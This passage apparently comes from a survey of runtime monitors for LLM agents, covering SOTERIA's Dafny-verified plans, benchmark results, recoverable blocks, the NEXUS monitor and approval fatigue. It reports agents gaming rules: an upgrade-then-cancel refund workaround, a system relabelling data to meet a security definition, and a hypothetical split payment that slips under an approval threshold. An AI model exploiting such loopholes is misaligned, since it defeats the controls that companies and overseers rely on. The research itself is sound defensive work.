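Some τ-bench tasks also require the agent to leave the database unchanged, such as when the airline should refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6.0 percent on the shop tasks. Such an agent breaks no rules, so its safe success rate would be higher than that of every agent Sah and colleagues tested. A safe success rate means little unless the tasks require the agent to do something, or results for the tasks that do are reported separately.

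### Verifying a route before the first call

A monitor that checks one call at a time can let an agent reach a point where it has no permitted way to finish its task. For example, the agent might cancel a faulty payment and only then learn that the treasurer, who must approve the corrected one, is away. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for a permitted sequence of calls that completes the task before the agent calls any tool.

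The first step is to write two kinds of rules for each business domain. A tool contract states what must be true before a tool call and what is guaranteed to be true after it. A policy rule constrains the order of calls and the data that passes between them, for example "a refund amount must come from the reservation". A language model drafts the rules, and people check them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

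For each task, a language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which each state is a stage of the work, each arrow carries at most one action, and a condition called a guard determines when the agent may follow the arrow. In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel. If it is more, refuse.

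Dafny, a program that proves statements about code, then checks the plan. It works with everything known at a state s, written Σ(s), which includes the results that earlier tools have guaranteed. It has to prove three things:

- **Every call meets its tool's contract.** If a call has guard g and the tool requires P, then Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- **The plan can't get stuck.** If the guards leading out of s are g₁ to gₙ, then Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The two guards in step 3 cover every possible number of hours. If the second had been "more than 48", a booking made 30 hours ago would have had nowhere to go, and Dafny would have rejected the plan. It also rejects plans with states that no run could reach.
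- **Every path obeys the policy.** The airline requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. No path in this plan contains that check, so the proof fails. The planner learns which rule failed and adds the missing step.

The planner gets up to eight retries. If some rules remain unproved, the agent uses the best plan so far, with a warning about each of those rules.

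To keep plans short, the planner can call sub-plans that Dafny has already verified for standard procedures such as cancellation. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. However, plans can't contain loops, so an accounts assistant could not plan to keep checking a payment until the bank answers. It could only plan to check a fixed number of times and then ask somebody.

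#### From the plan to the run

The language model that carries out the plan may still depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call together with the record of the run so far, and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The monitor then returns a message with the rule and what is missing. For example, if the agent tries to cancel without the flight check, the message is an instruction to run that check first. The agent also gets a list of the plan's remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive.

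By default, the plan is only a guide, so if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan, which suits payments better but would stop that harmless lookup.

The plan also helps with requirements that blocking can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it. Dafny can prove that every path through the plan includes the read. If the agent ignores the plan after writing the file, the monitor can only report the missing read at the end, as Ray's theorem about gates implies.

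#### Results

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks. They compared Soteria with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt and with three kinds of monitor: a language model that judged each call, a system of behavioural contracts, and AgentSpec.

Soteria's runs contained no violations. The best rate of violation-free runs for any baseline was 93 percent. For every combination of model and benchmark, Soteria also had the highest safe success rate, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test:

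| Benchmark | Best baseline, completed | Best baseline, completed safely | Soteria, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

As with Agent-C, the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. If they misread or missed a clause, the monitor would not block actions that broke it, and the score would not count those actions as violations.

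A rule's exact wording can determine whether it blocks a workaround. The airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings at any time. In one recorded run, an agent without a monitor upgraded a reservation to business class, cancelled it, and received full credit on the benchmark. He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their published formula for this rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking the reservation up again after the upgrade. System Z similarly met its definition of security by changing the labels that the definition relied on.

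The gain in finished work is better evidence, because it doesn't depend only on how the researchers count violations. On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria completed at least as many tasks as any baseline, even when tasks completed with violations are counted. On Toolathlon it sometimes completed fewer. Opus finished 30.2 percent of those tasks without a monitor and 18.6 percent with Soteria. Toolathlon has only 43 tasks, so the smallest reported gain there, 4.7 points, comes from two tasks.

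Much of the gain in the shop came from giving Opus a plan that named the next step, not from blocking actions. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information for an exchange or a return and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had the plan.

One test added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, which gives some idea of what each part contributes. The figures are safe success rates.

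| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, not verified | 44% | 32% |
| Verification added | 46% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 60% | 62% |

The monitor made the largest difference, so blocking raised the safe success rate for agents that had a plan to fall back on. The test doesn't include Soteria's monitor without a plan, so it can't separate the plan's contribution to the recovery from that of the reason given with each block.

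Soteria's advantage over other monitors is also uncertain for weaker models. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was also more expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan after each customer message. With Opus on the airline tasks, it cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 without a monitor.

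### What makes a block recoverable

After a block, the agent can still finish if some sequence of permitted calls leads from the current state to a correct result, and if the agent can find that sequence. The first condition depends on the rules and on what the agent has already done. The monitor can help with the second by giving a reason that points to the next step. For the accounts assistant, that could look like this:

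| Blocked call | Reason given to the model | Way forward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an €8,000 invoice | The treasurer has not approved this invoice | Request approval |
| Pay without the invoice's key | The key is missing | Send the call again with the key from the company's software |
| Email supplier A a text based on B's record | A may not read B's record | Write the email without that record |
| Pay invoice R-881 | The company has already settled this debt | Report the invoice as paid |

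In the last row, the correct result is not to pay, so a test that treated every unpaid invoice as a failure would penalise the right behaviour. In the third row, if A could see the assistant's messages, the reason itself would leak the fact that the company had compared the two suppliers.

Other systems also provide evidence that blocking need not reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, a small model finished far more tasks with a monitor than without one, and Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C raised GPT-5's task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

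A monitor can also respond with something milder than a refusal. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's plan and allows it, blocks it, returns it for revision or asks the user to confirm. Each response has a penalty: 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for a revision, 0.3 for a confirmation and 1 for a block. The monitor always blocks a plan with two critical rule violations. If a plan has one, the monitor uses a statistical risk score to choose between blocking it and asking the user to confirm.

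On 128 synthetic plans, the monitor chose the response that the researchers had marked as correct in 64 percent of cases, up from 37 percent with rules alone. It was already good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, and the risk score didn't improve this. Choosing the right response was much harder than recognising the danger. If the monitor chooses wrongly, it could let a forbidden plan through by confirming it, or leave work undone by blocking a plan that needed only a small repair.

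### When people approve by habit

Confirmation by a person protects the company only if that person reads the requests. Suppose the monitor sends confirmation requests for harmless runs at the same rate that Tether mistakenly blocked them, 4.7 percent. For every 1,000 harmless runs and one harmful one, the treasurer would get about 48 requests, 47 of which should be approved.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of habit in 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents to public projects. The programmers' approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The submissions didn't get shorter, and approvals of code by human authors in the same projects fell over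 the same months.

This is consistent with habituation, but the agents' code may also have improved, which would justify approving more of it. The researchers had no direct measure of its quality. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to longer queues.

Many users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures in user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not judge it.

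*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. It also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Replacing approval requests with rules doesn't help if the rules are poor, since policies that the participants wrote themselves stopped fewer of these actions than either approving each action or having a model review them.

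Having people approve a whole plan instead of each step can reduce the number of approval requests. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this design and several others, including requests that explain why an action is risky. Most products still show only the raw command on a single line. Developers claim both few requests and high security for only one design, which asks for approval only when the estimated risk is high. The survey found no product that uses it.

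For the accounts assistant, the monitor could request approval only for new or changed bank accounts, and show the old number, the new one and the amount. It should keep requesting approval even after thirty approvals in a row, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not just one action. Suppose the treasurer refuses an €8,000 payment to a new account, and the assistant then proposes two payments of €4,000, each below the amount that requires approval. A monitor that recorded only the refusal of the €8,000 call would allow both. It should record that the treasurer refused to pay this debt to this account, so that the refusal covers any other way of sending the same money.
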